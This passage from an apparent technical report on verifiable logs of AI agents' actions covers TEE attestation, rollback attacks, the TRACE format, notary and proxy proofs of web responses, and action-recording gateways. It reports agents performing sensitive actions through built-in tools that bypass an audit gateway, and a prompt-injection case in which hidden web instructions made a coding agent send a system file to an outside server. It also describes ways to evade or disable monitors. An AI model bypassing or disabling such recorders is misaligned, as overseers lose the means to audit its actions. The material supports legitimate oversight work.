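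With Nitro Enclaves, the auditor relies on AWS's virtualisation software to measure the program correctly and protect the attestation keys. That is acceptable if the suspect is an AWS customer, for the same reason that an auditor might trust Amazon's assurance that a storage bucket is locked. The attestation would not help in a dispute with Amazon over one of Amazon's own agents.

A logger doesn't need a GPU, but Nvidia's evidence matters when someone asks which model chose the action. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system that combines TDX evidence for the virtual machine with a separate report from each GPU. Neither the TDX evidence nor the GPU reports automatically identify the model. Sokolov points out that someone has to include the model file in the measurement, and that many deployments don't. The invoice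 company rents its model from a provider, which would have to do this on its own servers.

Since 2025, several academic teams have shown that people with physical access to a server can defeat the protection of current TEEs and, in some cases, forge attestations. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist such attacks.

This is a serious problem for agent logs, because the suspected operator may keep the server in its own building. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession makes attacks easier, and describe trusting only specific devices rather than everything a manufacturer has made. An auditor could apply this by accepting evidence only from processors that a cloud provider confirms are in its data centres. The operator would then need the provider's help, or access to those data centres, to tamper with the hardware. Evidence from a server on the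 operator's own premises deserves much less weight.

### The cost of running in a TEE

Most recent measurements are of language models, which require far more computation than a logger. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compares two models with and without protection on a rented Google Cloud server.

| Study | Hardware | Cost of protection |
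|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel TDX and SGX, without a GPU | Under 10% of throughput, under 20% more latency |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Nvidia H100 | 4% to 8% of throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | Nvidia H100 with TDX | 15% and 17.5% of throughput, 22% and 28% longer until the first word |
| Asad and Grunseid | Nvidia B200 with TDX | 1% to 3% of throughput when tuned, 30% to 40% with standard software |
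| Jin and colleagues | AWS Nitro Enclaves | 25% to 38% longer for responses and guardrail checks |

Wang and colleagues report throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide by the slower, protected throughput. The table divides by the unprotected throughput, which is the usual baseline for a loss.

Asad and Grunseid explain why the figures for GPUs vary so much. Calculation on the GPU takes almost no extra time, but each instruction the processor sends to it travels over an encrypted channel and takes about 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a test with about 181 instructions per step, protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the instructions into one, the slowdown fell to 4%. They work for Confidential.ai and may have a commercial interest in a low figure, but they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine.

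Attestation itself adds little to this overhead. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that attesting the processor and the GPU together caused no slowdown beyond that of the protected virtual machine.

None of these studies timed a logger by itself. Jin and colleagues come closest, since they ran an agent's software in the TEE and sent its model requests to outside services. Their server cost $0.192 an hour (about $140 a month), compared with $0.0104 an hour (about $8 a month) for a small ordinary server that could run the same agent. Theirs cost more mainly because a Nitro Enclave has to hold its entire operating system and software in memory. A small logger might fit on a cheaper machine, and a company could share one among many agents.

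### Restoring an old state

A TEE loses the contents of its memory when it restarts, so the logger has to keep its signing key, record count and latest hash in a file on the operator's disk. It can *seal* this file by encrypting it with a key available only to the same software on the same processor. The operator cannot read or edit a sealed file, but can mount a rollback attack by copying the file and putting the copy back later.

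Suppose the company copies the file after the manager's approval, when it covers r0 to r4. The agent pays the supplier, and the logger signs r5 to r7. The company then stops the logger, restores the old file and starts the logger again. The logger has no record of the payment, so if it next receives a postponement, it signs the postponement as r5. The company now has two conflicting logs, both signed by the attested key, without having modified the software.

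A *monotonic counter* is a number in protected hardware that can only increase. The logger increases it with each record and stores the same number in the sealed file. After r7 the counter is at eight, but the number in the restored file is five, so the logger does not start.

Crashes complicate this. If the logger raises the counter before saving the file, a power cut between the two steps leaves the file one record behind. The logger then refuses to start although nobody has cheated. Saving the file first avoids the lockout but allows an attack:

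1. With five records in the log, the logger saves a file that contains the payment as r5. The company cuts the power before the counter rises.
2. The company restarts from the five-record file. The logger saves a different file, in which r5 is a postponement, raises the counter to six and releases its signature.
3. The company restores the file with the payment. It contains six records, which matches the counter, so the logger continues from it.

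*Attested append-only memory* prevents this by storing hashes instead of a bare number. A small trusted component has numbered slots, accepts only one value per slot, and signs statements of the slots' contents. The logger saves r5 to disk, writes h5 to the next slot, and only then releases its signature. After a crash, the logger can fill an empty slot with the hash of the record on disk, but nobody can replace a hash already stored. The auditor can also send a nonce and receive a signed statement of the last filled slot, which would expose a truncated log.

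If a processor has no suitable memory or counter, TEEs on several other machines can store the latest number and hash. The logger asks a majority of them to confirm each new record. As with witnesses, two conflicting versions of r5 could both get a majority only if at least one machine confirmed both. These *replicated counters* add a network exchange to every record or batch. They also have to keep their state through restarts, because an operator who controls all five machines could otherwise erase it by switching them off together.

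Placing the machines with different organisations removes that option. An outside witness can serve the same purpose if the logger fetches the newest checkpoint from it at every start and does not continue from an older one. Each request needs a nonce, or the company could replay an old answer from the witness.

### Research on attested agents

Work on attesting agents is at an early stage. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists action logs tied to attested software among the field's gaps and describes adapting TEEs to language models as a significant engineering challenge.

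Jin and colleagues built the most complete example, for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and answer messages on services such as Telegram. The TEE measures a public program that contains the guardrail and relays the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. The developer's private agent is loaded after this measurement, so its instructions stay secret. In simulated attacks, verification caught all 10 modified guardrails, all 100 altered attestations and all 100 altered responses. A company could use the same arrangement to attest a public logger.

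Sokolov attached a record of an agent's action to evidence from a TPM. The experiment used a software imitation of a TPM and an invented record, so it tested the procedure, not the security of any hardware. The verifier accepted fresh evidence with the expected measurements. It rejected evidence replayed under a new nonce and a forged outcome presented with genuine evidence, and it flagged a changed value representing a swapped model.

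Sokolov also separates the verdict on the machine from the one on the action. The log might show a payment as *authorised* while the machine is *contested*, meaning its measurements do not match the expected ones. An auditor who saw only the verdict on the payment would miss the reason to doubt it.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting the actions of agents on supercomputers instead of their code. Its system, AEGIS, attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job, and looks for patterns across agents on the same cluster. This addresses a weakness of code measurement, since an unmodified agent can still misbehave. However, the verdict depends on which actions AEGIS can observe.

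One goal of IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft format for agent conversation records, is to use RFC 9334 evidence to show how software recorded a conversation.

### TRACE

Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence (TRACE) is a proposed common format for attested records of agents' work. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing software, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. *TRACE v0.1* (2026) includes a sample record for a payments agent:

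| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Agent | An identifier and the time of issue |
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights |
| Runtime | Type of TEE and its measurement |
| Policy | Hash and version of the rules, and whether the software enforced them |
| Data | A label, "confidential" |
| Tool calls | One hash of the transcript, and the number of calls |
| Build | The system that built the software, and a hash |
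| Appraisal | A verifier's verdict on the evidence |
| Registry | An address in a public append-only log |
| Key | A public key |

For the invoice run, the tool-call field would contain a single hash and the number eight. An auditor with the full transcript could check it against the hash, but no one could tell from the TRACE record alone that the agent had paid anyone. A payment made outside the attested software would not change either value.

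The project describes each field as "independently verifiable", which is too broad. The hardware can attest that a particular program labelled the data "confidential", but not that the label was right. The sample also includes a hash of the weights of one of Anthropic's Claude models. A company that uses such a model over the internet cannot measure the weights, so it would have to rely on the provider for this hash.

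Infosecurity Magazine quotes OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, as saying that widespread use of TRACE would let companies "prove what they [the agents] actually did". TRACE could do so only for actions that pass through correct, attested software. The project's reference software applies policy to tool calls at the MCP boundary. It runs on SEV-SNP, TDX and Nvidia GPUs, so it also depends on the manufacturers of that hardware.

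OPAQUE introduced TRACE in June 2026 and contributed it on 25 August to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The foundation now governs TRACE, so OPAQUE should no longer control the format alone. This does not make TRACE an approved standard. The June release was version 0.1, a developer preview, and came with a warning that later versions might be incompatible.

It is also unclear who will host the technical work. The Linux Foundation's announcement (2026) originally named the Coalition for Secure AI, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that the foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the coalition from their statements. The foundation counts nearly 135,000 downloads of the software in its first ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the figure does not show how many companies run TRACE or whether any auditor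 has relied on its records.

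## Proving what a website or API sent to the agent

An attested harness records whatever a website sends, so it can run exactly the published code and still record a wrong account number. Suppose that in r2 the invoice agent takes the account number from the supplier's payment page instead of the company's database, and the €12,400 goes to a stranger. The company says the page showed the stranger's account number, but the supplier denies it. The company's log contains a copy of the page, but the company could have written that copy itself.

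### Why a saved TLS session is not evidence

Agents and browsers connect to websites over TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. A connection starts with a handshake, in which the server proves its identity with a signature and the two sides agree on secret session keys. The server then encrypts its reply with a session key and adds a tag (a message authentication code).

The server's signature covers only the handshake. The company holds the same session keys as the supplier's server, so it can encrypt a page it wrote itself and compute a valid tag for it. A complete recording of the session, with all its keys, therefore shows that the company connected to the supplier's server but not what the server replied. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of TLSNotary, an open-source project that tries to solve this problem, warns that a client can "trivially generate fake transcripts locally".

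More elaborate proofs about the same recording have the same weakness. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes that an agent produce a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier of a statement without revealing the data behind it. The proof would show that the server's certificate is valid, the session keys follow from the handshake, and the tag matches the reply. These checks would also pass for a reply the company wrote itself, unless an outside party took part in the connection.

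### Signatures by the website or tool

The simplest remedy is for the supplier's server to sign the page with a key the company doesn't have. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), an IETF standard also known as RFC 9421, defines how to sign chosen parts of a web request or response. For the payment page, the server would do the following:

1. It hashes the body of the page and puts the hash in a header, using the format in another standard, RFC 9530.
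2. It signs this header together with the response's status code, the address the agent requested and the time.
3. It sends the signature with the page, and the company stores both.

The second standard is essential. In June 2025, a petition on the IETF's HTTP mailing list called for wider use of RFC 9421, enforced by regulators where possible, to sign responses that contain users' data. A reply pointed out that RFC 9421 doesn't itself require a signature to cover the content, so someone would first have to write a profile that specifies what to sign. RFC 9421 also allows message authentication codes in place of signatures, but those would not help because the company would again hold the key.

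A Signed HTTP Exchange contains a web page and a signature that covers both its address and its content. Google promoted the format so that browsers could load a page from a cache and still trust its origin. It suits public pages because it excludes responses that set cookies or otherwise depend on the visitor. Each signature expires within seven days, so an auditor who checks it later would need a timestamp to show that the company obtained the page while the signature was valid.

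*Notarized Agents* (2026) applies the idea to everything an agent calls, including MCP servers, APIs and other agents. Each service would issue a signed receipt for the request it received, and the agent's owner could check the receipt with public infrastructure and the owner's keys. The operator can't forge these receipts because the service holds the signing key. They prove what a tool returned only if the signature also covers the response or its hash.

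With a signed page, the company needs no notary or special hardware, and the TLS version doesn't matter. But the company has to show the whole page to prove one line, because the signed hash covers the entire body. A tool's server could avoid this by signing a separate salted commitment for each field. The main obstacle is that the supplier has to cooperate before any dispute arises, and it has little reason to produce evidence that a customer could later use against it.

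### A notary that holds part of the session key

If the website won't sign its replies, an outside notary can join the connection so that the company never holds the full session keys while the reply can still be changed. Dan Smidt proposed this on a Bitcoin forum in April 2013, according to TLSNotary (2025).

The split begins in the handshake. A TLS client normally chooses a secret number and sends the server a matching public key. Here the company chooses a secret a and the notary a secret b, and the server receives the sum of their public keys. If S is the server's temporary public key, the secret from which both sides derive the session keys is

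(a + b)S = aS + bS

The company can compute aS and the notary can compute bS, but neither can compute the other's half. They derive the session keys using secure two-party computation, a technique for calculating a result from two secret inputs without revealing either input to the other party. The session then continues as follows:

1. The company and the notary jointly encrypt the request. The notary doesn't see its text.
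2. The server sends its encrypted reply, and the company commits to that reply.
3. The notary releases its part of the keys, which it has withheld until now, and the company decrypts the page. It could now forge a different reply, but that reply would not match the commitment.
4. The notary signs a statement that covers the commitments.
5. In a dispute, the company reveals the parts of the page it wants to prove. The verifier checks them against the notary's signature and checks the server's identity against its certificate.

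The company can hide its password or any other part of the session. The notary learns only the time, the lengths of the messages, the number of round trips and the encryption method. It does not learn which website the agent visited. TLSNotary's *Notarization Phase* explains that the website needs no changes. To the website, the session looks like an ordinary connection from the company.

An auditor who arrives after the session, perhaps months after, has to trust the notary. The project's FAQ claims that the protocol has no trust assumptions, but that is true only for a verifier who takes part in the session. A company that colludes with the notary, or runs one itself, holds both halves of the key and can forge any page. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) describes such a proof as convincing only to "whoever trusts the verifier that witnessed it". The supplier and the auditor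 therefore need to approve the notary beforehand, as they would a witness for the log.

*DECO* (2019) uses the same kind of split and emphasises proving statements about hidden data. The company could prove that the account number on the page equals the one in r5 without revealing the number. But a statement about part of a response can mislead. If the supplier's site repeats a visitor's search term, the company could search for the stranger's account number and reveal only the part that contains it. *DECO* treats this as an attack on the data's context. A verifier can guard against it by requiring proof that the number appeared in the payment field.

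TLSNotary supports only TLS 1.2. Nearly all websites still accept TLS 1.2, but much current software now uses TLS 1.3 instead. *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026) sets out the IETF's rule that new protocols can't rely on TLS 1.2. In May 2026, the roadmap of PSE, the Ethereum Foundation team behind TLSNotary, listed work on TLS 1.3 as paused. Support for quantum-resistant handshakes is further off. IPTF, an Ethereum group working on privacy for institutions, calls running the necessary key exchange inside the two-party computation an unsolved problem.

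### A proxy that records the encrypted traffic

Two-party computation is slow, but a proxy can avoid most of it. The company connects to the supplier's website over ordinary TLS through an outside proxy, which forwards and records the encrypted traffic. The company holds the full session keys and could use them to forge a reply, but the forgery would not match the encrypted reply the proxy had already recorded.

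The recording alone is not enough. TLS commonly encrypts data with AES-GCM, and someone who can choose the keys can construct an encrypted message that yields two different texts under two keys, with a valid tag for both. The company therefore has to prove that it is using the session's real keys. TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode* describes the proof:

1. The company proves in zero knowledge that it knows a master secret from which the session keys follow.
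2. It shows that these keys fit the "Finished" messages, which close the handshake and depend on both the master secret and everything the two sides have sent.
3. It proves the value needed to recompute the tags on the server's data. The proxy recomputes them and compares them with the tags it recorded.

The company can then reveal or hide any part of the page, as it can with a notary. Reclaim Protocol's *Proxying Is Enough* describes a commercial service that works the same way. The proxy signs the encrypted request and response, and the company proves facts about them.

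The company and the proxy must not collude, and the proxy must reach the real website. If the company controls the network between the proxy and the supplier's server, it can let the genuine handshake through and then insert its own page, encrypted with the session keys it holds. A proxy on the company's own network is therefore weak evidence of what the website sent. The same attack fails against a notary, because the company lacks the full keys when the reply arrives.

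The supplier's server receives a connection from the proxy instead of the company. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) warns that many websites block requests from data centres, and that avoiding the block by using a home connection adds another party who could interfere. The proxy's operator also learns which website the agent visited. TLSNotary's proxy mode proves the key derivation of TLS 1.2. A proxy can also forward TLS 1.3, but the proof must then follow that version's different key derivation, as it does in academic designs such as Janus.

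### A TEE that makes the request

A program in a TEE can fetch the page itself and sign what it received. Attestation shows which program did this, so the company can't substitute one that fabricates pages. The program is an ordinary TLS client, so it can use TLS 1.3 and needs no cooperation from the website. The site may still block its address, as it might block a proxy's. The program can leave out whatever its code is written to omit.

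The industry often calls all these systems "zkTLS", after zero-knowledge proofs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that the name is wrong for TEE-based systems, which don't use such proofs.

Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money for cryptocurrency, recently moved from a proxy to AWS Nitro Enclaves to verify its users' payments. According to TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026), Peer reports that verification now takes under a second instead of about thirty seconds. TLSNotary, which offers a rival method and says it is not neutral, concedes that the move made forgery harder. Peer used to hold the only signing key and could have confirmed a payment that never happened, but now someone would have to subvert AWS to do that.

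TLSNotary's objection concerns privacy, because the enclave receives the user's login token and sees the entire response, whereas a proxy sees only encrypted data. Anyone who broke the enclave's protection could steal the login as well as forge a page. The payment page in the invoice dispute is probably public, so the company would lose little by showing it to an enclave. An agent that logs in to a bank would risk much more. In either case, the enclave should not run on the company's own premises.

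| | Website signs | Notary | Proxy | TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website must cooperate | Yes | No | No | No |
| Who could forge the page | Only the website or a thief with its key | Company and notary together | Company and proxy together, or a company that controls the proxy's route to the website | Whoever can break the TEE or misuse its attestation keys |
| What the company can hide | Nothing in the body, unless the website commits to fields separately | Any part | Any part | Whatever the program omits |
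| TLS 1.3 | Works with any version | Not in TLSNotary | Not in TLSNotary | Yes |

TLSNotary also suggests running the verifier's side of its protocol inside an enclave. The enclave would protect the signing key, while the page and login would stay on the company's machine.

### The cost of proving 500 pages

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives the average time for one proof over ten runs, with a 1 KB request and a 2 KB response, on a desktop computer with a simulated network. The connection speeds come from TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026), which used the same network profiles.

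| Connection | Notary | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Cable, 20 Mbps | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Mobile 5G, 30 Mbps | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fibre, 100 Mbps | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

The notary is slower mainly because the company has to upload about 30 MB of data for the two-party computation before it connects to the website. The upload takes about 52 seconds at 5 Mbps and about one second at 1 Gbps, so an agent in a data centre would wait much less than one on a home connection. Using the notary also takes about 40 exchanges of messages, so a distant notary is slow.

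Web pages are usually larger than 2 KB. In TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026), the project tested responses of up to 51 KB on the cable profile, with a slightly older processor. If the company reveals the whole response, it can simply give the verifier the key to it, and the size of the page has almost no effect on the time. Hiding even one byte of the response requires a zero-knowledge proof for everything the company reveals. For an agent that reads 500 pages of 51 KB, one after another, these measurements give the following totals:

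| | Time per page | 500 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Notary, whole response revealed | 14.5 s | 2 hours |
| Notary, part of the response hidden | 17.4 s | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| Proxy, whole response revealed | 1.6 s | 13 minutes |
| Proxy, part of the response hidden | 4.6 s | 38 minutes |

With a notary, the company would also upload about 15 GB to prove 25.5 MB of pages. A formula in the project's FAQ, which predates these tests, gives about 18.5 GB. Running several sessions at once would shorten the wait but not reduce the upload.

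Both totals assume that each page arrives in a single response. Many pages load their content through further requests, and if the account number arrives in the response to one of those, the company has to prove that response instead. Notaries may also limit the size of a session. A public notary that Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) used in *VET Your Agent* accepted at most 16 KB of incoming data, too little for any of these 500 pages.

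A TEE adds far less delay. Grigor and colleagues measured a program in a TEE that relayed calls to language models, and it added between 3 and 170 milliseconds to each call. At that rate, proving 500 pages would add at most about a minute and a half, although the responses in the test were only about 1 KB. Signatures by the websites would add even less delay.

Few companies need proof of all 500 pages. The agent could read them normally and reopen only the payment page through a notary before it pays, which would add about 15 seconds on the cable connection. The agent would have to pay the account shown in this second response, because the site might have changed since the first. The company can't prove the earlier visit once a dispute arises, because the notary must take part while the connection is open.

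### What a genuine page leaves open

Suppose the company proves that the supplier's server sent the stranger's account number at 10:14 on the day of the payment. The supplier can no longer say that the company invented the page, but the number may still be wrong. An intruder may have changed it on the supplier's website, or an employee may have mistyped it. The company and the supplier must still settle why the site sent that number and who should bear the loss.

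The supplier may produce its own copy of the page, with the correct number, from a visit at 10:15. Both copies can be genuine, because a server can send different pages to different visitors. An intruder might show the false number only to the company he is trying to defraud. A proof covers one connection, so it does not establish what anyone else received.

The verifier also has to check the website's name, because a fraudster can obtain a valid certificate for an address that differs from the supplier's by one letter. Every proof about a page from that address would succeed. The verifier has to check the time too, since Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not prevent someone from presenting an old proof as new. Without a reliable date in the proof, a company could use a genuine page from March to justify a payment in September, after the supplier had changed banks.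 The company could also open the page ten times and keep only the session that suits its case.

### From the page to the agent's decision

Even a correct and recent page does not show why the agent paid. The harness may never have passed the page to the model, or the model may have taken the account number from an email. Grigor and colleagues address this part of the problem by using TLSNotary to prove the agent's exchanges with the model provider. They assume that whoever runs the agent may be dishonest.

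For the invoice run, such a proof could show that the company sent the model a conversation containing the payment page, and that the model replied with a request to pay the account listed there. Together with the proof of the page, this would establish that the account number went from the supplier's server to the model before the model output the payment request. It would not prove that the page caused the request, since the conversation might also contain the number elsewhere.

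Grigor and colleagues tested this with 500-byte requests and 1 KB responses. The table gives the mean time per message in seconds:

| Model | Direct call | Through a TEE | Notary, 1st message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
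| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

They prepared connections for later messages while earlier ones were still running, which hid much of the set-up time. They summarise the calls as typically taking less than three times as long as direct calls, but four of the five models exceeded that by the 32nd message. The direct calls in the comparison carried only one short message, so the model's work on a longer conversation may explain part of the increase.

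The rest comes from the size of the requests, because each call sends the whole conversation again. The formula in TLSNotary's FAQ estimates that a notary adds about 10 MB of upload for every kilobyte the company sends, compared with 40 KB for every kilobyte it receives. On that estimate, receiving a 51 KB payment page under proof adds about 2 MB, but forwarding the same page to the model under proof adds about 510 MB. Summarising old messages would reduce the upload, as Grigor and colleagues suggest, but the proof would then show that the model received a summary the company may have written.

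They also built a trading agent that combines two of the methods. A TEE fetches public market prices, and a notary covers the calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, which contain a secret access key and private instructions. A trading decision took 5.8 seconds this way, or 4.2 seconds when the model calls also went through the TEE. An invoice agent could similarly use a TEE for the supplier's public page and a notary for the model calls.

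Services that sit between agents and tools make it harder to prove what a website or API sent. *TrustedARI* (2026) considers a routing service that helps build an agent's requests, and finds that existing notary designs either expose the text to that service or can't join the separate pieces of a query efficiently.

Grigor and colleagues concede that the agent's operator can still suppress results or reveal only some of them. For example, the company could run the model several times on the same invoice and keep only the proof of the run in which the model requested the payment the company wanted.

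## Gateways and proxies that record every action passing through them

A company that proves individual web sessions can choose which ones to prove, but it has less choice if a gateway between the agent and its tools records every action as it happens. In the invoice run, the harness would send the payment request to the gateway, which would record it and pass it to the bank. If the harness then left r5 out of its own log, the gateway would still have a record of the payment. This works only if the agent has no other way to reach the bank.

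### The reference monitor

The principle behind such a gateway comes from a study for the US Air Force. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, considered computers shared by people with different security clearances, any of whom might write a program to bypass the operating system's controls. He concluded that security features added to an existing system would not stop such a user, and that designers had to build the controls in from the start. Security engineers call the resulting design a reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to use a file or other resource, and it has to meet three requirements:

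- The system always invokes it, so no program can go around it.
- The programs it watches cannot alter it.
- It is small enough for someone to analyse and test thoroughly.

If an agent can bypass the gateway that records its actions, the log may be incomplete, and if the agent can alter the gateway, the records may be false. If the gateway is too complex to check, a verifier cannot rule out a fault that drops records.

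Anderson also warned against relying on teams that attack a system to test it, because their attacks can reveal flaws but can't show that none remain. Similarly, a month of logs with no sign of a bypass does not show that the agent had no way around the gateway. To rule that out, someone has to list the possible routes and close them.

Li and colleagues apply the three requirements to agents and conclude that a rule in the prompt cannot meet them, because the model receives untrusted text in the same input and that text can override the rule. A second model used as a monitor has a related weakness, since it also reads text the agent controls. A gateway that only records actions avoids this problem because it does not judge them.

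The third requirement is hard to meet in practice. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) puts a gateway inside the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system, where sandboxed agents cannot reach it. But the kernel has about 194,000 lines of code, and the gateway consults a language model about tool calls, so an auditor would have a lot to check.

### Five places to record

| Recorder | What it sees | What it misses | What the agent would need to act without it |
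|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy for model traffic | Prompts, requested tool calls and reported results | Whether the harness really made the calls | A program that runs without the model, or access to another model |
| Gateway for tool calls | Tools, arguments and, if it forwards the calls, results | Tools built into the harness, and what happens inside a tool | Another tool or credential for the same resource |
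| Network egress proxy | Destination, time and size of outgoing connections | Encrypted content, unless it decrypts the traffic, and local actions | Another network route |
| Operating-system observer | Programs, files and connections on one machine | The purpose of an action, and actions on other machines | Another machine, or the rights to switch the observer off |
| Tool's own server | Every request it receives, in full | The agent's task and its other tools | Another service with the same effect |

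A proxy for model traffic receives the harness's encrypted connection, decrypts and records the messages, and forwards them to the provider over a second connection. It would record the model's request to pay €12,400 and the confirmation that the harness sent back, but the harness could have fabricated it. The agent can also run a script that makes many more requests without calling the model again, and the proxy would not record those requests.

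A gateway can record only the tool calls that the harness sends through it. Son explains that MCP servers run either as remote services or as programs on the developer's machine. A local server exchanges data directly with the harness, so a network gateway can't record those calls unless the company moves the server behind it. MCP doesn't require a safety check before the harness calls a tool.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a gateway for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The gateway carries calls to MCP servers, messages to other agents and, optionally, model traffic. It records each call with the policy decision and an identifier that links the call to other records of the same task. When a company approves a tool, the gateway also stores a hash of the tool's description, which an investigator could use to check whether someone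 later changed the description.

A network egress proxy carries all traffic that leaves the agent's machine. TLS encryption hides the content, so the proxy would record a connection to the bank but not the amount. To read the content, the company has to install its own certificate on the machine so that the proxy can decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic. The proxy then also handles the agent's passwords. A comparison made entirely on the machine, such as r3, produces no network traffic for the proxy to record.

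An operating-system observer can watch or intercept local actions. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls before the kernel carries them out and sends network requests through a proxy, which puts them into the same format as the system calls. It can therefore block one harmful operation inside a tool call and let the rest proceed.

The bank receives the full payment request whichever route it takes, so the agent can't use the account without the bank seeing it. The other four recorders depend on how the company configures its own systems.

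### Recording inside the harness

Wang and colleagues call these outside methods *boundary interception*, as distinct from *integrated instrumentation*, in which developers put logging code into the harness or the framework it uses. Of the 16 logging approaches they compare, they name four that intercept actions at a boundary. Only two of these combine what they intercept with detailed information from inside the agent's software.

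Logging code built into the agent's harness can record details that an outside recorder has to reconstruct, such as the agent's plan or a retry after an error. But this code runs only if the harness calls it. Son shows that an agent able to run code in the same process as a safety library can skip or replace the library, because both have the same privileges. An agent could do the same to a logging library in its process.

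Combining the two methods still relies partly on the harness. If several agents share a gateway and the harness supplies the session identifier, an error in the harness could cause the gateway to record the invoice agent's payment under another agent. Giving each agent its own credential for the gateway prevents this, provided the agents cannot use one another's credentials.

### AgentSight

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe an observer that needs no changes to the agent's software. It uses eBPF, the Linux feature behind the NITRO logger, to collect two streams of events:

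- Probes in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL copy messages before the library encrypts them and after it decrypts them. These messages include the prompts and the model's replies.
- Probes in the kernel record new programs, opened files and network connections. AgentSight follows every program that the agent starts, including scripts started by other scripts.

If a program uses an encryption library without a probe, AgentSight can record the connection but not the text.

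AgentSight then links the model's replies to the actions that followed, using three clues: which program started which, whether the action came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether a filename, address or command in the reply also appears in the system call. These links are evidence of cause but don't prove it, because a script the agent started earlier could act within the same window for an unrelated reason. Zheng and colleagues, however, claim that the clues definitively establish cause.

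In one test, a web page contained hidden instructions that made a coding agent send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37, and captured the sequence from the page to the transfer. A second language model then read the trace and identified the attack.

To measure AgentSight's overhead, Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on each of three tasks, three times with AgentSight and three times without. AgentSight added 3.4% to the time for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and less than 0.4% for compiling. They claim an overhead below 3%, which is true of the average but not of the first two tasks. The 4.9% is 1.1 seconds on a 22.5-second task, and a remote model's response time could vary by that much between runs.

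AgentSight describes the kernel and network boundaries as tamper-proof, but its design includes no hash chain or signature. An agent with administrator rights could stop AgentSight, or edit its files if they stay on the same machine.

### aiAuthZ

Kodathala's aiAuthZ gateway runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. It checks both who asked for an action and whether that person may have it done. For the invoice payment, it would work as follows:

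1. The finance manager sends an instruction with a message authentication code, computed with the manager's secret key. The code covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a random number that the gateway accepts only once.
2. The gateway checks the code. It also checks that the message's time is within 300 seconds of its own clock, then records the manager as the session's active user.
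3. The harness requests the payment and includes the identifier of the manager's message.
4. The gateway checks whether the manager's role may use the payment tool, whether the arguments are allowed, and whether the manager's workspace has exceeded the rate limit for that tool.
5. It adds the decision to its audit chain.
6. It allows or denies the call.

The audit chain records every authentication result and tool-call decision in a single numbered sequence, so it could show that the manager's message reached the gateway before the payment request. It also records denied calls with the reason, which could let an investigator see an agent repeatedly trying to use a forbidden tool. During verification, aiAuthZ reports whether the first fault is a missing number, a broken link or an altered entry.

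By default, the gateway only returns a decision, and the harness then makes the payment itself. In this mode, the chain proves that the gateway allowed a payment to a certain account, but the harness could still pay a different account or make no payment. In an optional mode, the gateway forwards the call, so it can record what it sent and what came back.

The manager's code is weak evidence against the operator because the gateway holds the same secret key, so whoever controls the gateway could forge an instruction from the manager. Kodathala acknowledges this and suggests public-key signatures for companies that need to convince an outsider.

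He measured a decision time of 0.006 to 0.030 milliseconds, compared with 1.1 to 12.5 seconds for the model calls. The decision time leaves out the network trip to the gateway. *Auditable Agents* reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, including the trip over HTTP, for *Aegis*, another gateway that checks calls before they run. Over 1,000 calls, 99% of the delays were no more than 23.1 milliseconds. At the median, the eight invoice calls would take about 66 milliseconds longer in total.

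Kodathala says each decision includes two encrypted database writes. Son estimates that saving a record to permanent storage takes about a millisecond, so the aiAuthZ measurements probably did not include waiting for the disk. A gateway that waits for the disk would still be fast compared with the model.

Strict policies can block legitimate actions. In a simulated banking test, aiAuthZ allowed payments only to known recipients. It blocked all seven calls that would have helped the attacker, but also a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. If such refusals are frequent, staff may be tempted to give the agent another way to pay, and the gateway would not log those payments.

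### Withholding credentials and network routes

An agent that holds the bank password and has an open internet connection can bypass the gateway. Kodathala tested two agent harnesses with the aiAuthZ gateway connected but their own shell, file and web tools still switched on. The models carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools and never contacted the gateway. The gateway's log had no record of the action but would still have passed every integrity check.

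He proposes three remedies, from weakest to strongest:

- *Check the configuration.* A program looks for built-in tools that overlap with those behind the gateway and reports an error if it finds any. The company has to repeat the check whenever someone changes the configuration.
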